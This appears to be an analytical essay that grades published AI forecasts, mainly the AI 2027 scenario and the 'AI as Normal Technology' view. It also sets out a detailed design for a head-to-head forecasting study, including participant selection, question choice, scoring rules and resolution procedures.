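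A pace below 100% doesn't refute the authors' own forecasts, because the scenario was faster than their medians. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. If strong AGI arrives in the scenario about 30 months after publication, a median of mid-2028 implies about 77% of the scenario's pace, and mid-2031 implies 40%. A result of 65% is therefore slower than Kokotajlo's median implied but faster than Lifland's.

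### What counts as the prediction

Two of the grades depend heavily on what the graders take the original prediction to be. METR's time horizon at 80% success was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the authors' April 2025 model. But the graph they had published contained an error, and the time horizon was growing only 0.66 times as fast as that curve. A critic could reasonably treat the graph as the original prediction, and the authors could reasonably use the model instead.

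The other case is "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI software. Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast and that, by the authors' own estimate, it was advancing at only 17% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo replied that the figure was low mainly because the authors had revised their estimate of the starting point. To use invented numbers, suppose the authors believed in April 2025 that AI was speeding up research by 25%, and expected 50% by early 2026. They later decide that the true figures were 5% and 30%. The gain is 25 percentage points in both cases, so they predicted the slope correctly. Measured from the original starting point, though, research has gained only 5 of the expected 25 points, a pace of 20%. Both descriptions are accurate, but overestimating the starting point is still a real error, because research with little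 help from AI has further to go before the feedback loop takes hold.

Outside graders have scored the scenario both higher and lower than its authors did. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found reality about one month behind, with the predictions for August 2025 essentially fulfilled by the end of September. A month is a large share of such a short period. If predictions for the end of August came true a month late, reality took six months to do what the scenario did in five, which is a pace of 83%, compared with the authors' 65%. At that pace, predictions for the end of 2027 would come true more than six months late.

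By July 2026 more data had come in, and Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that the pace was more like 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave a range of 70–90%. That update no longer counts the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 or the computing predictions for late 2025. The benchmark predictions include SWE-bench Verified, where the best score had risen by only 2.5 of the 13 points predicted, so dropping them tends to raise the estimate. Dropping the computing predictions probably lowers it, since most of them were on pace. A running estimate of speed has to replace old predictions with new ones, but a record of accuracy should keep them. Part of the rise from 65% may come from the change in the list.

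The biggest miss acknowledged in the August grading concerned how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, though the authors wondered whether they had picked a poor survey to measure it. The scenario also has China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened.

### Forecasts that keep moving

The same authors have revised their forecasts of the larger milestones several times. An "automated coder" is an AI that the leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose. A "superhuman AI researcher" meets a similar test for the company's whole research staff.

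| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| February 2026 | Full coding automation | 2029 | early 2030s |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) attributes the move to earlier dates mostly to faster growth in METR's time horizons and to how impressive the newest coding models were.

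The largest revision came in November, after METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR considered a speedup of 1.3 to 3 times plausible and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

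This supported their worldview but was also a failure of their model. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Their simpler methods give different dates for what follows. Extending the recent trend in the quality of AI's research judgement gives July to September 2027, while extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a sympathetic blogger, agreed with the direction of their update but put the chance of the 2027 milestone at somewhat under 50%.

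AI's contribution to AI research was graded far behind schedule in February and well ahead of it in November. The two estimates measure slightly different things, and AI improved a good deal in between. But neither quantity can be observed directly, and a grade that changes this much based on one organisation's judgement is weak evidence for either side.

When forecasters revise their predictions, graders must also decide which ones to score. Scoring only the latest forecast lets people improve their record by changing their minds just before the outcome is known, while scoring only the first gives them no credit for learning. It is better to score every forecast and weight each score by how long the forecast stood. Suppose that in April 2025 someone gives an event a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2027, raises this to 60% in November 2026, and the event happens. The first forecast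 has a Brier score of 0.64 and stood for 19 months, while the second scores 0.16 and stood for 13. The weighted average is 0.445, much worse than the 0.16 for the final forecast alone.

Even this method works only if forecasters keep answering the same question. Since August 2026 the authors have forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They acknowledge that they hadn't made this assumption clear before, and that some of them had been making it all along. Graders therefore can't be sure whether the earlier dates depend on it.

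### What the gradual side has committed to

*AI as Normal Technology* contains no schedule, so nobody can calculate a pace for it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the core of their thesis is a causal account of how technology affects society, and that none of the specific effects AI might have is essential to it. They consider this a very weak claim and say many readers find it almost tautological. Such a claim is hard to refute, and for the same reason, events consistent with it add little support.

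The *AI as Normal Technology* side has come closest to making dated predictions in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay with three *AI 2027* authors that Asterisk published in November 2025. The essay lists what both sides expect. It grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where people from both camps looked for near-term disagreements they felt strongly about and, to their surprise, found none.

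| Shared expectation | Date | How firmly they hold it |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system outscores the best humans on essentially all current benchmarks | 2027 or 2028 | Possible |
| Strong AGI has not arrived, and people still do most jobs | Early 2029 | Probable |
| AI cannot independently discover new science | Early 2029 | Probable |
| AI still can't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website | End of 2029 | Would not be that surprising |
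| AI isn't reliable enough for settings that demand high assurance | 2029 | Possible |
| AI spreads through the economy fairly gradually | Until strong AGI | Expected |
| AI matters at least as much as the internet | None given | Expected |

A claim that something is "possible" can't be scored, because it is compatible with both a 20% and a 70% probability. The firmer expectations can be scored, but both sides share them, so the Bayes factor is about 1 whatever happens. If AI independently discovers new science before 2029, as some people would say it already has in mathematics, both camps will have made the same mistake, and a neutral reader will have no reason to move towards either.

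The main differences are in the longer-term predictions. *AI 2027* predicts that strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI is developed and deployed in that time. *AI 2027* also predicts that AI's unreliability at booking flights will probably be fixed within ten years, and plausibly within five, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer. They also expect that for at least 50 years there will be many jobs that people do better than the best AI.

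A question about whether strong AGI will arrive by an early date would provide strong evidence only if it does arrive. Suppose the transformative side gives it a 40% chance by that date and the gradual side gives it 2%. If it arrives, the Bayes factor in favour of the transformative side is 20. If it doesn't, the factor in favour of the gradual side is 0.98/0.6, or about 1.6. Even if the gradual side is right, the evidence for its view could remain weak for years.

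The newsletter Second Thoughts wrote that the two views do not diverge in their predictions before strong AGI. Lifland replied that there would be a good deal of evidence earlier but that it would need careful interpretation, and he worried that people would fail to update because none of it would be conclusive. The newsletter then changed its sentence to say that the views do not diverge "much". The joint essay says its writers are still working together on measures that would distinguish their two futures.

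### Todd's comparison

A grader can also include more forecasters. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, the public, company leaders and Todd himself over 18 months. Todd had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so several of his forecasts were on record alongside other people's.

| Question | Forecast | What had happened |
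|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most others lower | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | Todd 23%, others lower on average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Most 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
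| Work tasks assisted by AI by the end of 2025 | Most about 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median about 2054, Todd 7% by December 2027 | Apparently solved in September 2026 |

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had come somewhat closer. He found company leaders slightly too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that what they promised in 6 months would take 6 to 18 months would have been about right. He ranked *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

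For most questions he compared a central forecast with the outcome, and for his own LEAP forecasts he checked whether the outcome fell inside his interval. Neither method is a proper scoring rule. Three of the five LEAP outcomes fell inside his intervals, and the other two fell outside because progress was much faster than he forecast. If these were 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about 26% of the time even on independent questions, so the number of misses is weak evidence about his calibration. The direction of the misses is stronger evidence, although mathematics and programming scores largely share a cause.

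His explanation of the errors should help other forecasters. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which equal steps of progress are roughly equal changes in the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71, close to the 0.81 for a rise from 10% to 20%, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.20. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% and a forecaster adds two points for the next year, the forecast will be far too low.

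The choice of questions affects the result. Nearly all the questions concern what models can do or what AI companies earn. On the wider economy, Todd noted that most forecasters, himself included, had rightly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, while the best score was 81%. A comparison based on that coding benchmark would have found forecasters too optimistic, but the same respondents underestimated AI companies' revenues by a factor of about two.

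Todd graded several of his questions in October, though they close at the end of December. If a quantity can only rise, a grader can tell that a forecast was too low as soon as the quantity passes it, but can't tell that one was too high until the deadline. Early grading therefore turns up underestimates first. Todd says his own median of $225 billion for the revenue of leading AI companies may prove too high, but in October it could not yet count as a miss. Early grading can't explain away a FrontierMath score three times his forecast, but it did tilt the October tally towards the conclusion that everyone had been too cautious.

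Todd did not compare the two worldviews directly either, since nobody in his comparison forecast on behalf of the gradual view. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and found three of its major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The grader also stated in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, so readers can tell if the standard later changes. The same practice would be useful to anyone who tries to compare the two worldviews directly.

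### Why both sides can claim 2026

The best score on FrontierMath rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026. AI adoption rose more slowly, with the share of US firms using AI going from about 18% to 22% in eight months on one Census Bureau question, according to figures cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. If that share follows an S-shaped curve at a constant rate, it will reach 50% in a little over three years and 90% in about nine.

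Richard Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, read this as support for the gradual view. He separated the prediction that AI would improve very quickly, which he thinks was clearly right, from the prediction that it would transform the world. He argued that the more accurate the first prediction proves, the more puzzling it is that growth and job losses have not appeared. The transformative side answers that adoption by AI companies matters first, so a survey of ordinary firms is little help in judging the feedback loop. Kokotajlo and Lifland also point to revenue as a sign that businesses are finding ways to use AI despite the difficulties. Second Thoughts accepted that the revenue is extraordinary for such a young technology, but thought it very low for systems as capable as the benchmarks imply.

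The two camps trust different evidence. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania says that people who consider AI normal prefer market indicators, while their opponents listen to people inside the industry and extrapolate capability trends. Even data from inside AI companies hasn't resolved the disagreement. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff work with AI. He found that the length of real tasks AI could handle at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would suggest. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark. The AI Futures Project's November update relies mainly on evidence from Anthropic, which Naam largely left out because it had not released comparable data, so both sides could be right about the companies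 they describe.

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario of AI's development written in 2021, gives a longer record to score than AI 2027. Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the older scenario reads like a slightly garbled but reasonable history. Williams counts it in favour of those who expect rapid change. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that its technical predictions were eerily accurate, but say its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and Kokotajlo conceded this. The split fits the gradualists' claim that social effects are harder to predict than capabilities, but it doesn't show whether those effects will be slow.

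Events in 2026 fit both worldviews, largely because both expected them. The joint essay had already allowed for saturated benchmarks alongside gradual diffusion. The best place to look for evidence that could count against the transformative side is the list of markers the AI Futures Project set in February for the end of 2026.

| Marker for the end of 2026 | Value in or implied by *AI 2027* | Latest reading |
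|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion | About $65 billion in September |
| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion | Near $1 trillion in spring, then about on schedule |
| Speed-up of AI software research | 1.9 times | 1.7 times for AI progress overall, inferred in November |
| METR's 80% time horizon | About three working weeks | 3 hours in April |

The last row is the most awkward for the transformative side. Three working weeks are about 120 hours. If Todd's forecast of 6 hours is right, the measured horizon will end the year at a twentieth of the marker, more than four doublings short. Under the authors' newer model, the horizon would have to be about a year to stay at the scenario's speed. They can answer that such long horizons are hard to measure and that they now put more weight on uplift. That may be right, but they chose the new measure after seeing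 part of the result. They had also warned in February that even by the end of 2026 it would probably be hard to say with high confidence whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

### Public bets

A bet removes some of this freedom. Both parties have to agree on an event, a deadline and a judge, and neither can later switch to a question that came out better for them. One documented example is Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Christiano put at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. If the gold-level result of July 2025 satisfied the bet's terms, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. This update requires no argument about pace or categories, but it is small, and it doesn't help decide between the two worldviews because both men take the possibility of transformative AI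 seriously.

Bets between the camps tend to fail because the two sides can't agree on definitions. On Astral Codex Ten, a reader challenged someone who gave a 25% chance to AGI by 2027 and, if it arrived, a 50% chance to AI doing half of all knowledge work within ten years. The challenger first wanted "knowledge work" defined, with jobs created by 2030 counted in the total. He also argued that his opponent should be willing to bet that employment would start to collapse in 2027 or 2028. But the stated beliefs imply only a 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5% chance of AI doing half of knowledge work by about 2037 through that route, so someone who holds them could sensibly refuse an even-odds bet on 2028.

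People who give an event 40% and 2% can both expect to profit from a bet at any price in between, so the price alone doesn't show how far apart their probabilities are. If they also publish those probabilities, others can work out the Bayes factor.

Bets are also hard to arrange because someone who expects AI to make money worthless, or to kill everyone, gains nothing from winning a bet on it. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay first and the other person to repay more if the world is still ordinary at the deadline. Suppose the sceptic pays $100 today. If the other person sees a 40% chance that the debt won't matter by the deadline, any repayment below $100/0.6, or about $167, looks like a good deal to them. A sceptic who puts that chance at 2% needs a little over $102, plus interest, to come out ahead.

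## Setting up a head-to-head study: participants, questions and scoring

A research team running a new study can set the questions and scoring rules in advance, whereas anyone grading published predictions has to use questions that one side chose and rules written afterward. A workable study would have 150 participants: 50 who hold the transformative view, 50 who hold the gradual view, and 50 in between. They would all forecast the same 40 questions in the same two weeks and revise their forecasts every six months. The last questions would resolve after about two years, which gives adoption and productivity time to change without losing too many participants. Groups of 50 are large enough because, if people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, doubling a group to 100 cuts the error variance of its average forecast by only about 2%.

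### Who belongs to which camp

The easiest way to form the camps is to ask participants which one they belong to. They then have little reason to complain that the researchers mislabelled them, but the labels mean different things to different people. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor call electricity transformative, so someone who fully agrees with them could honestly tick a box for "AI will be transformative".

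Asking when AGI will arrive has a similar problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Different framings of the same definition moved the answers by 10 to 15 years. A study that sorted participants by their AGI dates would partly be sorting them by what they take AGI to mean.

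Peer nomination finds people whom a camp recognises as its own. In 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran an eight-week follow-up to the XPT, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics debated the risk of catastrophe. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism community nominated the worried participants. People found through one network know the arguments well, but they may also share friends, reading and habits of thought. All the worried participants were specialists, while nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. If the sceptics had gone on to make better short-run forecasts, nobody could have told whether the reason was their view of AI or their practice at forecasting.

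It is better to sort participants by what they believe, using two screening questions. Participants first estimate the chance that AI will do most of the research at a leading AI company by the end of 2030. They then estimate the chance that, if this happens, the US economy will grow by more than 8% in some year before 2040. People who answer above 50% to both questions join the transformative group. People who answer below 20% to the second join the gradual group regardless of their first answer, because the gradual view is about AI's effects. Everyone else falls in between.

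People who answer carelessly are overrepresented at the extremes. If 60% of the variation in answers is stable, two groups whose first answers averaged 50 points apart will average only about 30 points apart when researchers ask again. The team should therefore ask the screening questions twice, a month apart, and put people in a camp only if both answers place them there. It should also leave the screening questions out of the score.

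Each camp should contain the same mix of superforecasters, AI specialists and economists, so that differences between professions don't explain differences between camps. Finding matching participants will take some searching but is possible. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI. Participants can say which camp they identify with, and their peers can also nominate them to a camp. If the winning camp changes when the team regroups people by either method, readers should treat the result as fragile.

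### Who speaks for a worldview

Readers will care more about a study if famous advocates take part. But a crowd's median has a built-in advantage over any individual's forecast, so the main comparison should be between the medians of equal-sized groups. The advocates' own forecasts should be scored separately, against those of individuals from the other camp.

The median forecaster may also be a different person on each question, so a group's medians can together describe a world that none of its members expects. To guard against this, each camp should choose two or three advocates, who submit their own forecasts before seeing their group's medians. They then have a week to state in writing where the medians misrepresent the camp's view. This makes it harder to claim later that the wrong people translated the worldview into probabilities.

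The study includes people whose views fall between the two camps to test whether accuracy rises steadily from one camp to the other or is best in the middle. The team has to allow for this middle group's scoring advantage. Suppose the camps forecast 60% and 20%, and the middle group forecasts 40%. If the event happens, the middle group's Brier score is 0.36 and the two camps average 0.40. If it doesn't, the figures are 0.16 and 0.20. The middle group beats the camps' average by 0.04 either way, even if it knows nothing the camps don't. To show that moderate people have better judgement, the group would have to beat the midpoint of the two camps' forecasts.

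Researchers should also test whether each side understands the other. Each participant writes 200 words making the opposing camp's case as one of its members would. Members of that camp then read pairs of texts, one genuine and one imitation, and guess which is genuine. If 20 judges each read a different pair, random guessing would produce 15 or more correct answers only 2% of the time, so that result means the imitations were poor. Participants should also predict the other camp's median forecast on ten questions, because these predictions are easier to grade than essays.

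Understanding the other side's arguments may not lead to agreement. The groups in Rosenberg and colleagues' study summarised each other's arguments well, but at the end their median estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were still 20% and 0.12%. The team shouldn't exclude people who fail the test, since that would make the camps less typical, but it can check whether the result also holds among those who pass.

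### Participants who distrust probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor are the obvious advocates for the gradual side, but they object to part of the method. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are guesses, and that governments should not use them to justify restricting anyone's freedom. An insurer can base a probability on past cases, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligent AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasters can rely only on their own judgement, which varies enormously from one to another. In the XPT, the AI expert at the 75th percentile put extinction from AI by 2100 at 12%, at least a hundred times the estimate of the superforecaster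 at the 25th percentile.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that a good record on other questions can make such an estimate credible. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never forecasts below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each person forecasts a different set of events. They calculate that reliably detecting the exaggeration would take on the order of 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

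A head-to-head study does far better than this, because both people answer the same questions and their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. Their luck on everything else cancels out. If the lowest forecast that the second person will give is ε, the first person's average advantage in log score is about ε²/4 per question, and the variance of the difference is also about ε²/4. For a 95% chance that the better forecaster comes out ahead, the number of questions needed is roughly

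1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000

when ε is 1%. The Brier score needs a similar number. No study will ask 100,000 questions, so their conclusion about extinction survives, although their calculation greatly overstates the difficulty for people who forecast the same events.

Hickman, who works at Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Readers interpret a phrase like "very unlikely" in very different ways. Numbers also let people follow a changing risk. In the winter before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, news outlets contradicted each other about whether it would happen, while the Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% two weeks before the attack. This is a good argument for putting probabilities on one-off events that will soon resolve, but a weaker one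 for putting them on extinction, since no outcome will arrive in time to correct the estimates.

One of Hickman's examples helps her opponents because its probabilities contradict each other. She imagines someone who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day. This person gives such an attack a 1% chance. But a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate. If a forecasting professional can make this mistake, participants will too, so the software that collects their forecasts should flag contradictions as they type.

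The two sides of a head-to-head study disagree less about forecasting than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, and agree that skill in predicting milestones is evidence that a forecaster will do well in future. They worry more about vague or diluted outcomes. For example, more than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters together gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number because the question only required AI to do well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but thought it meant little for policy.

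The study should therefore leave extinction out of the score, and it can offer other formats, such as a range, to people who still dislike giving a single number. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 0.37%, although 0.1% may describe the belief better. Suppose a member of the gradual side answers 10–30% where the transformative side says 60%. If the event happens, the Bayes factor in favor of the transformative side is between 2 and 6. If it doesn't, the factor in favor of the gradual side is between 1.75 and 2.25. The team would report both ends of the Bayes factor's range, and limit participants' ranges to 20 percentage points so that nobody can answer 0–100%.

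Participants can also predict the order of events. The team lists six milestones, such as AI doing most AI research, AI assisting a quarter of all working hours, and a year of 4% productivity growth, and asks in what order they will happen. Six milestones make 15 pairs, and the score is the share of pairs in the right order, leaving out any pair in which neither event has happened by the end of the study. Random guessing gets half of them right on average. This format suits the gradual view, which is largely a claim about sequence and delay. But participants don't say how confident they are, so the team can't calculate a Bayes factor from their answers.

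The least demanding option is for participants to answer only near-term questions that public data can resolve. This keeps sceptics of long-range forecasting in the study but leaves out the distant and conditional questions on which the camps differ most. People who are sceptical of probabilities can still make firm predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The team could ask the pair what margin would count as meaningful and record the prediction as "no" instead of a probability.

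### Choosing the questions

The choice of questions can determine which camp scores better, so each camp should nominate the same number, say 40. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) drew up a research agenda in *Forecasting AI Progress* using a procedure worth adapting. Experts wrote down the questions they thought most important, and four facilitators merged duplicates and grouped the rest. The experts then rated each question from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility. Of 32 people invited, 15 took part and 12 completed the ratings. In a group that small, two or three extra members of one camp could change which questions are chosen, so a study of rival worldviews should average the ratings within each camp before combining them.

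People with no stake in the result should write the final wording and criteria, and both camps should then look for loopholes. Both camps should also say what they would conclude from each answer, because a question can have a clear answer and still not test what its writer thinks it tests. For example, Alexander thinks the prediction about geopolitical forecasting is a great test case, because if AI levels off at the standard of the best people, other skills may have a similar ceiling. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, a post in the newsletter AGI Friday, disputes this. Its author expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most things, but thinks that most of what people want to forecast is nearly as chaotic as next month's weather, so even a much better mind couldn't greatly improve on a simple rule. People from opposite camps could therefore give the same answer, and a "no"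 would not favour either worldview.

The questions should cover every step from the laboratory to society, since Sarma and colleagues find that much apparent disagreement comes from people having different steps in mind. A set of 40 could have eight questions each on capability, reliable products, adoption, economic effects and harm. Each step should count equally in the overall result, even if some questions can't be resolved, so that the winner doesn't depend on which step lost the most questions.

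In a pilot, twenty people who won't take part in the main study, ten from each camp, forecast all 80 candidate questions to show which ones divide the camps. But small pilots exaggerate disagreement. If forecasts within a camp have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between the averages of two groups of ten has a standard error of about 9 points. Even if the camps agreed perfectly, the 20 questions with the largest gaps would show an average gap of about 15 points. A second pilot with new people, using only the shortlisted questions, would remove most of this exaggeration.

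Deciding whether to choose the most divisive questions is harder. Suppose that the transformative camp gives 60% and the other camp 20% on 30 of the 80 candidates, and that they agree on the rest. A random draw of 40 would contain about 15 divisive questions. If the transformative camp is right and the questions are independent, those 15 would provide an expected 5.7 nats of evidence, and using all 30 would double that. But a team that asks only divisive questions learns nothing about how the camps do on ordinary ones, and some questions divide people only because the wording is unclear.

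The team can get most of both benefits by randomly drawing 27 of the 30 divisive questions and 13 of the other 50. It calculates the Bayes factor from all 40 answers, unweighted, and can expect 10.3 nats of evidence. To estimate how the camps would have done on the whole pool, the team weights each divisive question by 30/27, or about 1.1, and each ordinary one by 50/13, or about 3.8. The estimate still covers only questions the two camps thought to ask.

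### Six sample questions

The probabilities below are invented. All the questions cover the period up to 31 December 2028, though some of the data will appear a few months later.

| Step | Question | Source | Transformative | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does any AI system reach an 80% time horizon of 160 hours? | METR | 70% | 45% |
| AI research | Does an evaluator with inside access find that AI has at least tripled the speed of a leading company's AI progress? | METR, or another evaluator both camps accept beforehand | 60% | 15% |
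| Reliable products | Does an AI agent complete at least 95 of 100 flight bookings on ordinary airline websites? | A test that the team commissions | 85% | 50% |
| Adoption | Do at least 45% of US firms report using AI? | Census Bureau survey, with the wording used in 2026 | 55% | 20% |
| Economic effect | Does US output per hour grow by more than 3.5% during 2028? | First estimate from the Bureau of Labor Statistics | 35% | 8% |
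| Harm | Does a US agency attribute at least $1 billion of damage to a cyberattack by AI agents acting without step-by-step human direction? | Public statement by the agency | 20% | 8% |

Assuming the six questions are independent, together they would provide about 1.6 nats of evidence if the transformative side's numbers are right and about 1.4 if the gradual side's are. That corresponds to a Bayes factor between 4 and 5, so a study needs many more questions. The AI research question supplies nearly a third of the evidence, and the question about harm only about 4%, because both sides expect a "no".

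The rules for resolving a question can favour one side. Teams usually void a question when its data source disappears. But METR might stop reporting time horizons because AI had become too capable for its tests to measure, and voiding the question would then discard the outcome the transformative side predicted. The criteria should say that a horizon METR judges too long to measure counts as a "yes" if there is good evidence that it exceeds 160 hours. Every capability question needs a similar rule, because Sarma and colleagues note that scores on leading benchmarks often reach the maximum within two years of the benchmark's release.

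A threshold should lie a little beyond what a simple trend predicts. Extending the recent growth in firms' use of AI along an S-shaped curve gives about 40% at the end of 2028, so reaching a 45% threshold would require some acceleration. The flight-booking test doesn't rely on companies' own claims, but the team must keep the list of websites secret until the test so that developers can't prepare for it. One evaluator's judgement decides the AI research question, so the camps should agree on both the evaluator and the method.

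### Collecting the forecasts

Yes-or-no questions about quantities discard information. On the adoption question, 44% and 23% would both count as "no", although they suggest very different worlds. For quantities, participants should instead give the values they think the outcome has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of falling below. These values are called quantiles. For a forecast x of the quantile τ, and an outcome y, the penalty is

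τ × (y − x) if y is at or above x
(1 − τ) × (x − y) if y is below x

Raising x slightly adds 1 − τ per unit to the penalty when the outcome is below x and reduces it by τ per unit when the outcome is above x. These effects balance on average when the chance of an outcome below x is exactly τ, so honest answers get the best expected score.

Suppose the transformative side's quantiles for the share of firms using AI are 35%, 48% and 65%, the gradual side's are 27%, 36% and 48%, and the outcome is 41%. The transformative side's penalties are 0.6, 3.5 and 2.4, or 6.5 in total. The gradual side did better, with penalties of 1.4, 2.5 and 0.7, or 4.6 in total. To turn the quantiles into a Bayes factor, the team has to fit a probability curve through them, and the result can depend on how it draws the curve beyond the outer two quantiles. The team should choose how to draw the curve before the outcome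 is known.

Everyone should forecast in the same two weeks, since people who answer later know more. They should also put in similar effort. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. Paying everyone a fixed amount for 30 logged hours would narrow that gap.

An additional payment can reward accuracy. For each yes-or-no question, the team might pay

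$20 × (1 − Brier score)

This payment gives people only a weak incentive to report what they believe. Someone who believes 60% but reports 80% raises their expected Brier score by only 0.04, which costs them 80 cents. An advocate with a public reputation might accept that loss to look bold, so money alone won't keep people honest. A large prize for first place would do harm, because the best way to win it is to gamble on how fast AI will advance.

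Participants should make their first forecasts privately. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the XPT's published medians may anchor later forecasters, and seeing each other's answers would have the same effect on participants. AI forecasting software could have a similar effect. If people in both camps consult the same system and move towards its answer, the difference between the worldviews will shrink before anyone has measured it. Participants could use AI to look up facts for the first round, but should not ask it for probabilities.

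After the first round, the two camps exchange arguments and everyone may revise their forecasts, both then and every six months afterward. The team keeps each version with its date, since the first forecasts best reflect the worldviews and the later ones show who learns fastest. At each revision, participants should say what changed their minds. Of the six worried participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Without their explanations, the researchers might have attributed these changes to the debate.

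### Resolving the questions and announcing a result

Two people who have not seen the forecasts, and don't know which camp nominated which question, should judge each outcome independently. A third decides if they disagree. The team should publish every disagreement and show whether resolving those questions the other way would change the overall result. None of the three judges should work for an AI company or belong to either camp. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and whoever pays for the study should be independent of them too.

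Before the first forecast, the team publishes a plan for the analysis. It needs to settle at least these points:

- The logarithmic score decides the main result, and the Brier score serves as a check.
- Forecasts below 1% or above 99% count as 1% or 99%, so that a typing error cannot decide the study.
- Bayes factors appear for each of the five topics as well as overall, under several assumptions about how strongly the questions are related.
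- Everyone's first forecast counts, even if they later leave.
- Simple trend lines, with formulas and starting dates fixed in advance, compete alongside the camps.

The rule about people who leave matters because one camp may lose more members than the other, as the experts did in the XPT. If members whose forecasts are going badly tend to leave, a camp's record could improve just because they left.

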